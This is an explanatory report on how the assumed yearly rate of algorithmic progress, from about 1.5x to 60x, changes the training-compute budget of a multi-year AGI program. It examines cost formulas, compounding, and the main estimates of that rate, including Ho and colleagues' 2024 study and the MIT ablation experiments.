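# How the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the budget of a multi-year AGI program

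## How the rate of algorithmic progress enters a program's budget

An AGI program is an organised effort, often public and planned over several years, to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Computing power takes a large share of the budget because developers have improved AI systems largely by using more computation to train them. Planners therefore have to estimate what a training run will cost five or ten years from now. That cost depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast researchers learn to get the same result from less computing. Published estimates of this rate range from under 2x to about 60x a year. The rate compounds, so a disagreement that looks tolerable in next year's budget becomes enormous by the tenth year.

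### Definitions and units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, through better methods, including better training data, rather than better chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay, argues for the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms.

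The halving time is the time in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by half. To turn it into a yearly factor, which is what a budget needs:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

A halving time of 8 months gives about 2.8x a year, 6 months gives 4x, and 16 months gives 1.7x.

Some papers express the rate in other units. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) counts doublings of efficiency per year, so a gain of R over n years becomes log2(R)/n. Economists tend to prefer log points. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year (e^0.92, or about 2.5x), with a range from 0.42 to 2.02 (1.5x to 7.5x). His main input was the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given test score, not to train it, so his figure should not go into a training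 budget without checking.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper, did much to popularize this way of measuring progress in machine learning. It counted the training operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard picture-labelling test. By 2019 the count had fallen 44x, a halving every 16 months. The result was sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached nearly all of its final accuracy by the 62nd of 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x.

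The same paper defined effective compute as training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. Hernandez and Brown arrived at it through a thought experiment. They asked how much compute the models of 2012 would need to equal those of 2018 if they were given more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The largest training runs had grown 300,000x over those six years and efficiency had improved 25x, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. Nobody had scaled up the 2012 models, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

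### The cost formula

Hardware gains and algorithmic gains multiply, as Hernandez and Brown observed, and this gives a simple formula for the cost of one training run that reaches a fixed ability in year t:

cost in year t = (C / g^t) × (P / h^t)

Here C is the compute that the run would need today, P is today's price per operation, g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, and h is the yearly factor of improvement in hardware price-performance, the computing power that one dollar of chips buys. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a fairly good estimate of h. It puts the average gain at 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%, so h is about 1.49. If g is 3, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $224 million next year and about $560,000 in year five. The year-five figure ought to make a planner uneasy because it depends on both trends holding without a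 break for five years.

Rental prices for Nvidia's H200 chips have risen 160% since January 2026, and those for the older H100 have risen 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from the data provider Ornn and were published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For a program renting H200s this year, h was well below 1. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has reason to point out strong demand, but if these figures are even roughly right, the price of compute does not have to fall every year.

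P also includes factors that have little to do with chips, such as cloud providers' margins and how fully engineers keep the hardware busy. Hernandez and Brown gave an example from DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier cheaply. Entrants cut the cost of reaching a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only 10x by the paper's count. The formula also covers only a single run. It leaves out salaries, data purchases, failed experiments and the cost of running the finished model, which g does not reduce in the same way.

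Still, g dominates over a long program. Carried forward ten years, Epoch AI's interval for h gives a total hardware gain between 22x and 159x, a range spanning a factor of about seven. Raising g from 3 to 10 over the same period increases the total algorithmic gain by a factor of about 169,000.

### What compounding does

The table below gives g^t, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed ability would fall over t years if the yearly rate g stayed constant. These values are arithmetic rather than a forecast, because nobody has observed any of these rates holding for ten years for the ability of leading models.

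| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Fall after 5 years | Fall after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 7.6x | 58x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 243x | 59,049x |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 7,776x | 60 million x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 100,000x | 10 billion x |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 3.2 million x | 10 trillion x |

All five rows fall within the range of serious estimates. The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The 6x figure is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10x a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is its author's personal best guess, not an official Epoch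 AI estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives the published range as 3x to 60x.

The bottom right-hand cell gives an implausible result. At a constant 20x a year, algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed to match a current leading model by a factor of ten trillion over a decade. That would reduce 10^26 FLOP, the scale of today's largest runs, to 10^13 FLOP, the scale of the smallest test models that researchers train to study scaling. Either the rate slows long before then or the measured rate always reflected more than algorithmic progress.

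Small differences between estimated rates also compound over a long program. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, lists estimates from three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and remarks on how closely they agree. The agreement is close enough for most purposes, but over ten years an 8-month halving time gives 15 halvings and a 6-month halving time gives 20, which is a 32x difference in the compute bill. Even the common rounding of 8 months to "3x a year" (the exact figure is 2.83x) changes a ten-year estimate by a factor of 1.8.

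If two forecasts differ only in g, the ratio between them is (g1/g2)^t, because C, P and h cancel. Better estimates of chip prices or of the run's cost today therefore don't narrow this disagreement.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The rate in the formula could be either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how fast algorithmic improvements raise the best ability reachable with a given amount of compute.

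Catch-up progress is the easier kind to measure. An analyst picks a test score and tracks how the least training compute used to reach it changes over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this method and found 16x or 60x a year, depending on how one averages across levels of ability. It forecasts 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

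Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well last year's methods would have done with this year's compute, a problem Hernandez and Brown also ran into. Researchers usually infer the answer as a residual. They estimate how much ability should have risen from extra compute alone and credit the rest to algorithms, much as economists credit to productivity whatever growth they cannot explain by labour and capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this comparison and argues that the usual model behind it is wrong, because past algorithmic gains have been much larger at large scale.

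There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. A later developer knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. It may also be able to train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The same essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from while using 3% of the original training compute. Distillation saves compute for the developer making the copy, but somebody had to pay to train the original first, and the usual accounting leaves out that cost. According to the essay, distillation does not let a developer surpass the model it copies using the same compute.

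*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the sources of improvement in large language models, and its results illustrate the gap between frontier and catch-up rates of progress. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew by close to 5,000x, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5x. Yet the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000x. Part of that fall came from methods particular to one developer or one model, and 8,000x is the top of the range, so the 7.5x and 8,000x figures do not cleanly measure the frontier and catch-up rates. They do suggest that a rate measured on models that match last year's at lower cost is a poor guide to the cost of being first to reach a new level of ability.

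### Three kinds of program target

Which rate matters, and whether it changes the bill at all, depends on what the program has promised.

**A fixed-ability target** is a set level of ability that a program aims to reach, regardless of who else has reached it. The formula describes the cost of reaching this kind of target, which falls by a factor of g × h every year. With g = 3 and h = 1.49, that factor is about 4.5, so waiting a year appears to save nearly 80%.

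Choosing g is difficult. If the target is an ability that no one has yet reached, as AGI is on most definitions, the catch-up rate does not apply until another developer reaches it. Until then, the slower rate is safer to assume, whether the program is at the frontier or behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 3 before a rival reaches the target and 16 afterwards. Each year earlier that the rival arrives then cuts the program's later costs by a further factor of 16/3, or about 5. The cost estimate for a fixed-ability program therefore depends on a forecast, stated or not, of when other developers will succeed.

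With **a fixed sum**, the government decides what to spend each year, and better algorithms improve the result instead of reducing the cost. If the program spends the same amount on one training run every year, its effective compute grows by g × h annually, which is 4.5x at an algorithmic rate of 3 and about 15x at a rate of 10. After five years, the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 410 in effective compute, but the budget is the same under both.

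If ability rises by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in compute, as in the simplified picture in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, 410x is also a smaller gain in ability than it sounds, at about two and a half steps. The relevant rate here is frontier progress, and a program on a flat budget may get less of it than the published figures imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If developers stopped adding compute, ability would eventually stagnate however good the algorithms became. Most published rates come from a period when leading developers were expanding their compute very fast, whereas a program on a flat budget gets more compute only as chips get cheaper.

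**A frontier-matching target** commits the program to keeping level with the leading laboratories. Here g largely cancels out, because better algorithms make rivals' runs more productive too, and rivals have used the gain to build more able models, not cheaper ones. The program must therefore match their training compute, which has grown about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With chips improving 1.49x a year, the cost of a matching run rises by 5/1.49, or about 3.4x a year. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $425 billion in year five. A figure that large suggests that the 5x trend will slow, and it is probably not a usable budget estimate, but it does show the cost rising, whereas the fixed-ability formula shows it falling.

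The cancellation is exact only if the program's algorithms are as good as its rivals'. If they lag by some factor, the program needs that much more compute to reach the same place. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for the same ability. A public program that starts with open methods could be towards the less efficient end of that range. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how followers with less compute catch up with leaders, assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits from each improvement, but notes that secrecy and proprietary data could slow followers down considerably. For a program that aims to match the frontier, then, the uncertainty that affects cost is how far its own rate of progress falls short of the leaders' rate. A g of 10 adds nothing to the bill if everyone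 shares it, but if the program's g is 3 and its rivals' is 4, the bill is multiplied by about 4 over five years.

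## The 2024 study behind the figure of 3x a year

The claim that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about 3x a year usually comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. MIRI calls it the "canonical" paper on the subject. Most of its authors worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the rest at MIT. They released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, later that year. The numbers in the two versions differ enough to matter in a budget.

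### The sample

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 language models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 had all the data the analysis needed: a test score, a publication date, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the size of the training data. To keep a few papers from dominating, they kept at most three models per paper, which removed another 35 or 50 models (the paper gives both figures). The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude.

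The scores come from three collections of English text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older set of newspaper text. Models are tested on predicting the next word, and a model's error, or loss, falls as it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e^loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. They had reported it on these texts for many years, so a 2012 model can be compared with a 2023 one. The paper estimates that one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

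Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, models that look up text in an external database, and models compressed after training. Excluding distilled models probably makes the study understate catch-up progress.

### From test scores to a halving time

The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run. Ho and colleagues used the one known as the Chinchilla law, which dates from 2022:

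loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain at any scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in their main fit because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Including it shortened the halving time only from 6.1 months to 5.4.

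They then added the date to the formula by assuming that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors, so that a newer model performs like a larger old one. In the resulting formula, which they call an augmented scaling law, each of the two terms shrinks by a fixed percentage a year, in addition to any reduction from larger training runs.

The study estimates the rate of progress by comparing how much the loss falls with better methods and with greater scale. With the coefficients in the NeurIPS version, a year of better methods at a fixed dataset size cuts the data term by about 3.7%. Doubling the dataset with methods held fixed cuts it by about 2%, so matching a year of progress would take about 3.5 times the data. The same calculation for parameters gives almost no gain. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and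 the compute needed to reach a given loss halves in a little over six months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of their models and reported the median halving time, 6.1 months.

Nearly all of the measured gain therefore came through the data term. The split between data and parameters is uncertain, because across the resamplings a larger gain in data went with a smaller gain in parameters, and only the combined figure was stable. The study also cannot distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. A program that buys expensive data may be paying for progress that the 3x figure counts as free.

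### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

The study needs models of similar size from different years to measure the effect of better methods, and models of different sizes from the same year to measure the effect of scale. But researchers made their models bigger and their methods better at the same time, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

A hypothetical example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose each new model uses three times as much data as the previous year's, and the data term of the loss falls by 10% a year. If the exponent β is 0.03, tripling the data explains about 3.3 points of that fall, and the remaining 6.7 points imply a 9x yearly gain from algorithms. If β is 0.05, tripling the data explains 5.5 points, and the remaining 4.5 imply a gain of only 2.5x. Both values of β fit the hypothetical data perfectly, and both lie within the paper's own 90%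 interval of 0.02 to 0.05.

The real sample is better than that, because researchers kept training small models throughout the period and the ratio of data to parameters varied by more than five orders of magnitude. But Ho and colleagues list the overlap between scaling and better methods as a limitation, and in their 2025 paper on benchmark scores they call it a common problem in this kind of work.

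Comparing models from the same year can also bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell in which direction. If the best-funded laboratories also had the best methods, part of the apparent effect of scale is due to better algorithms, and the estimate is too low. If teams with few chips compensated with better methods, the estimate is too high.

### Choosing among ninety fits

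Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the formula, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients. They compared the 90 or so resulting fits by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted the formula to all but one language model, predicted the missing model's score, and repeated this for every model. They chose version 7, which has separate constants for each of the three tests but a single rate of progress. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. Version 10 predicted slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.042 against 0.048, but it gives a separate rate for each test, which is inconvenient for anyone who needs a single rate.

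Cross-validation gives good evidence that algorithms improved and much weaker evidence about how fast. Versions of the scaling law with no yearly trend had errors of about 0.064, so adding the trend removed roughly a quarter of the error. But versions that implied quite different rates often predicted almost equally well. One of them, which let transformers scale differently from older designs, did a little better than version 7. (The transformer is the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models.)

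The estimate also depends on choices that sound minor. Allowing for the similarity between models from the same paper shortens the halving time to 4.5 months. Counting every pass through the training data, instead of the size of the dataset, shortens it to 3.0 months. Also assuming a single pass wherever the number of passes is unknown lowers the median to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. Ho and colleagues rightly distrust these last two variants, because some models were trained on the same data hundreds of times and gained little from the repetition.

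In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues estimate progress more directly, without a scaling law. They picked a reference model and tracked how much compute later models used to reach about the same perplexity. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match a later model called ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. These are yearly factors of 2.0x and 1.7x, both well below 3x. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these estimates, because few later models qualified and the result depends on the reference chosen. Still, of the paper's estimates, these are the closest to what a program with a fixed-ability target needs.

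### The two published intervals

Ho and colleagues give a halving time of 8 months both on Epoch AI's website and in the NeurIPS abstract, but with different intervals. The website has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The abstract has a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year. This looks backwards, since a 90% interval from the same data should be narrower than a 95% one.

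| Version and method | Confidence level | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred formula | 95% | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| March 2024, ten best fits pooled | 95% | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9x (1.6x to 256x) |
| NeurIPS, preferred formula | 90% | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9x (2.1x to 12x) |
| NeurIPS, preferred formula | 95% | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.9x (1.8x to 32x) |
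| NeurIPS, all formulas pooled | 90% | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0x (1.4x to 133x) |
| NeurIPS, all formulas pooled | 95% | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 3.0x (1.4x to 10,000x) |

Most of the gap arises because the interval of 5 to 14 months assumes that the preferred formula is right and covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. The interval of 2 to 22 months pools the estimates from all the formulas that Ho and colleagues kept, so it also covers doubt about the formula. The March version already contained a pooled interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but its abstract used the interval of 5 to 14 months.

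For NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues also went through their data a second time and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred formula's median from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They changed the pooling as well. The March version took the ten best fits, and one formula could appear several times with different penalties. The later version took each formula once, at its best setting, which gave the weaker formulas more say. Reporting at 90% instead of 95% then hid part of the widening. (One passage in the NeurIPS text labels the 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval. That is almost certainly a slip, because the abstract and an appendix call it 90% and a footnote gives wider figures for 95%.)

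The fast end is not a serious forecast. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of it, and it depends heavily on rounding. A halving time of 1.7 months gives 133x a year, while the abstract's "around 2" gives 64x. Over five years, even 64x would cut the compute bill by a factor of a billion. The slow end is more stable, at 1.6x a year in the March pooled estimates and 1.4x in the NeurIPS ones, so a planner can reasonably treat about 1.5x as the pessimistic case for pretraining. The central figure of 3x matches the revised paper's pooled median halving time of 7.5 months slightly better than the 8 months people usually derive it from.

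### How much of the improvement came from scale

Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in their sample to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among factors that act together. For each factor, the method averages the improvement from adding it across every possible order of adding the factors.

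The share depends on which two models one compares. In the NeurIPS table, better use of data accounts for about 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) to a 2016 version called an LSTM, but about 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share most likely fell because spending on compute took off, not because algorithms slowed down. They also checked whether algorithmic progress sped up or slowed down at some point between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong sign of either, though their data could easily miss a modest change.

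These shares are a concern for a program on a flat budget, because historically most of the improvement came from the input that such a program holds nearly constant.

A cruder calculation in the paper has become better known than the shares. If the halving time of 7.5 months held throughout 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress would have been worth about 22,000x in compute over those nine years. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, according to the paper. The 22,000x is an extrapolation and is sensitive to the halving time. The preferred formula's 6.1 months would give about 210,000x, and the March version's 8.4 months about 7,400x. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000x between any two models in their data.

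Part of the total gain can be traced to particular inventions. The transformer was worth about 9.6x in compute at 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), or about 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The March version put the gain from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data at 2x to 4x, but the NeurIPS version lowered it to between 1.25x and 1.6x. Epoch AI's page still describes it as 8 to 16 months of progress. The formulas do not show where the rest of the total came from.

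### What the estimate leaves out

The study covers only pretraining. It excludes fine-tuning, prompting a model to work through a problem in steps, and adding a search procedure, all of which can greatly improve a finished model with little extra training compute. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models came into wide use, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

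The test is also narrow. Ho and colleagues argue that differences in perplexity broadly reflect real differences in ability, which seems fair over a span as long as 2012 to 2023. But AGI programs set their goals in terms of skills such as programming or research, and nobody has shown that a 10% fall in perplexity produces a fixed gain in those skills. Perplexity on short passages also captures little of a model's ability to handle long documents, which several recent inventions are meant to improve.

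The 3x figure also comes mostly from small models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while today's largest runs use more than 10^26. Ho and colleagues warn that some improvements fade as models grow and that others do little until models are large. For the same reason, they don't claim that anyone could now train a tiny model to match a big one. Applying their 3x to a program's largest future runs extends the trend at least four orders of magnitude beyond most of the evidence.

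### 3x as a default

The figure spread anyway, probably because it was the most careful one available. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the 8-month halving time when it introduces effective compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3x a year to show why inspectors will have to monitor more and more compute. In its example, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Assuming too low a rate is dangerous for inspectors because it leaves small clusters unwatched, while a budget with a fixed-ability target is at greater risk from a rate that is too high. The 3x figure is therefore cautious for such a budget but may be dangerously low for a treaty.

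*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, including post-training. It starts from the testing organisation METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It divides the growth of the horizon by the horizon's sensitivity to compute, then subtracts the growth of compute. The estimate's agreement with the 2024 study is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sensitivity comes from only two families of open models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

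The older, narrower interval was still in use in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives "2-6x per year" from a 2024 study, which matches the March version's preferred formula and not the NeurIPS abstract. In October, Tadepalli used 8.4 months (range 4.5 to 14.3) as one of the four estimates he pooled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 6x a year but adopts about 10x a year as a conservative figure for the growth of effective compute. The same paper has training compute growing about 4x a year, which leaves about 2.5x for algorithms, less than the 2024 study's 3x.

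Later estimates fall on both sides of 3x a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions on small training runs and could account for less than 10x of the 22,000x. They estimated from the wider literature that untested inventions add less than another 10x, which keeps the total below 100x. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at fixed data and model size at around 1.6x a year. Estimates from benchmark scores are mostly higher. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, has raised his own estimate, first to 6x and then, in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, to about 10x. The 10x figure includes post-training, so the rise alone is not evidence that progress sped up.

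## Experiments that account for only part of the measured gain

To check the 3x figure, Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the main language-modelling inventions from 2012 to 2023 and trained models with them again. Their experiments directly account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from test scores. Most of the rest appears only when the results are extrapolated to much larger training runs, because the most important inventions help more at larger scale. A program that does not enlarge its runs may therefore miss much of the progress behind the 3x figure.

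### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation removes one component from a system to measure how much it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and retrained the model at several learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each training step). They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. If the version with the older component needs 1.5 times as much compute, the newer component counts as a 1.5x gain.

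Most parts contributed little. A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, gave a 1.17x gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. The largest gain from a change to the network itself, 1.87x, came from moving the step that rescales its internal signals.

Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern transformer at once, which produced a model close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the gains measured for each component separately predicts that the modern version should be 3.55x more efficient, but the measured advantage was 1.33x. The measurement is rough, since reading the gain off individual training runs, instead of lines fitted through many runs, gives 2.7x. They explain the shortfall by saying that components suit the designs they come from, so putting one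 old component into a modern model exaggerates the value of the part that replaced it. They also found that papers proposing an improvement reported larger gains for it than later comparisons did. A forecast that multiplies published gains will overstate progress for both reasons.

The modern transformer needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few of a network's sub-networks run for each token. They took rough gains of 3x, 1.6x and 2x for these from other papers. The four numbers multiply to about 76x, hence the claim that the total is under 100x. The true total may be lower than 76x, since multiplying tends to overstate combined gains.

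A gain of 100x over 11 years is about 1.5x a year, and the 7.9x that the group measured itself is 1.2x a year. These yearly rates are conversions, not results from the paper.

### Why the gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues next trained each design at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20 million for the LSTMs. For each design they fitted a curve of this form:

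loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A is a constant for each design. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss above 1.9 falls as compute grows, and it was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Using ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9, but only 14% of the LSTM's. Halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

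Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's advantage at any scale:

LSTM compute / transformer compute ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.388

Here C is the compute used for the transformer, and every tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The table below applies the formula at four scales and spreads each gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The values are calculated from the published fits, and rounding in the exponents makes them differ slightly from the paper's totals.

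| Compute used for the transformer | Extra compute an LSTM would need | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6x | 1.2x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 91x | 1.5x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3,200x | 2.1x |
| 10^26 FLOP | 116,000x | 2.9x |

The inventions are the same in every row, and changing only the size of the run moves the apparent rate of algorithmic progress from 1.2x to 2.9x a year.

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the frontier in 2023 and calculate a total gain of 3,360x at that scale, or 2.1x a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and replacing a 2020 rule with the Chinchilla rule accounts for a factor of 3.7. They calculated the Chinchilla gain from published formulas without training any models, and it is more than double the estimate in the NeurIPS version of the 2024 study. All other refinements to the transformer account for a factor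 of only 2.6. One version of their paper gives a total of 6,930x, which also draws on estimates from the literature.

They compare their total with the 22,000x from the 2024 study and find a gap of 6.5x. But their total covers 11 years and the 22,000x covers only nine. Over 11 years, the same trend would give about 200,000x. It is fairer to compare the yearly rates, which are 2.1x from the experiments and about 3x from the scores.

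### Why there is no single yearly rate

If an invention's value depends on scale, the estimated rate of progress also depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is 2x more efficient than ordinary transformers at every size, so the yearly rate of progress relative to them is zero. A developer who already trains transformers saves nothing when the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows.

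The formula for the 2020 allocation rule implies that the Chinchilla rule is roughly 130x more efficient at 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of today's largest runs. A trend line anchored to 2020 would show this as very rapid progress, but a laboratory that adopted the Chinchilla rule in 2022 already has that benefit.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in August 2026. It separates the two rates using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. Along the path that leading developers followed, efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155x, doubling about every 13 months, or 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155x came from the switch to transformers, so the fixed-compute rate has been much lower since then.

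The average is a poor guide to any particular decade because 72% of the 3,360x gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from one change of architecture. A ten-year program might benefit from another change that large, or only from small refinements. The 2.6x gain from refinements between 2017 and 2023 is about 1.2x a year, not counting any gains from better data or mixture-of-experts designs.

### How far to trust the low estimates

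A note by the economist Parker Whitfill, which the MIT paper cites, gives some independent support for a rate below 2x a year. Whitfill corrected for the link between a model's compute and the quality of its methods, and found that the measured progress could be an order of magnitude smaller.

Progress on a fixed and fairly modest target suggests a faster rate. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700x between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year, without any need for larger runs. Some of the gain may come from keeping chips busier, since the measure is time and not FLOP, but the overall result is hard to reconcile with 1.5x a year.

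The MIT experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips and covered roughly 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, so extending the curves to 2023 means extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to over two million. The experiments therefore don't rule out a gain of 22,000x. They give good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but weak evidence about the exact size of the advantage at the frontier.

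A well-tuned LSTM might also have done better, which would shrink the measured gain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few of them have tried as hard with LSTMs. Better data could raise the gain, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and the best recent datasets may be worth more than the 3x they assumed. They used 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought points to later studies that put that gain at 7x and 20x, growing with scale. These larger gains would raise the total but also make it more dependent on compute. Another paper that Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes less useful as runs get larger.

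The study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it doesn't show how fast reinforcement learning or other training after pretraining improves. For a program planning its pretraining costs, 1.5x a year is a reasonable cautious estimate and 2.1x a reasonable central one, though actual progress could be slower than either.

### Does the rate depend on research compute?

Besides how much an invention is worth at different sizes of run, planners also have to consider whether inventions would arrive as fast if the program spent less on finding them. Researchers find them by running experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

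*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, builds this dependence into a model. It borrows an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is compute used for experiments, λ is the return to more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If E stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly.

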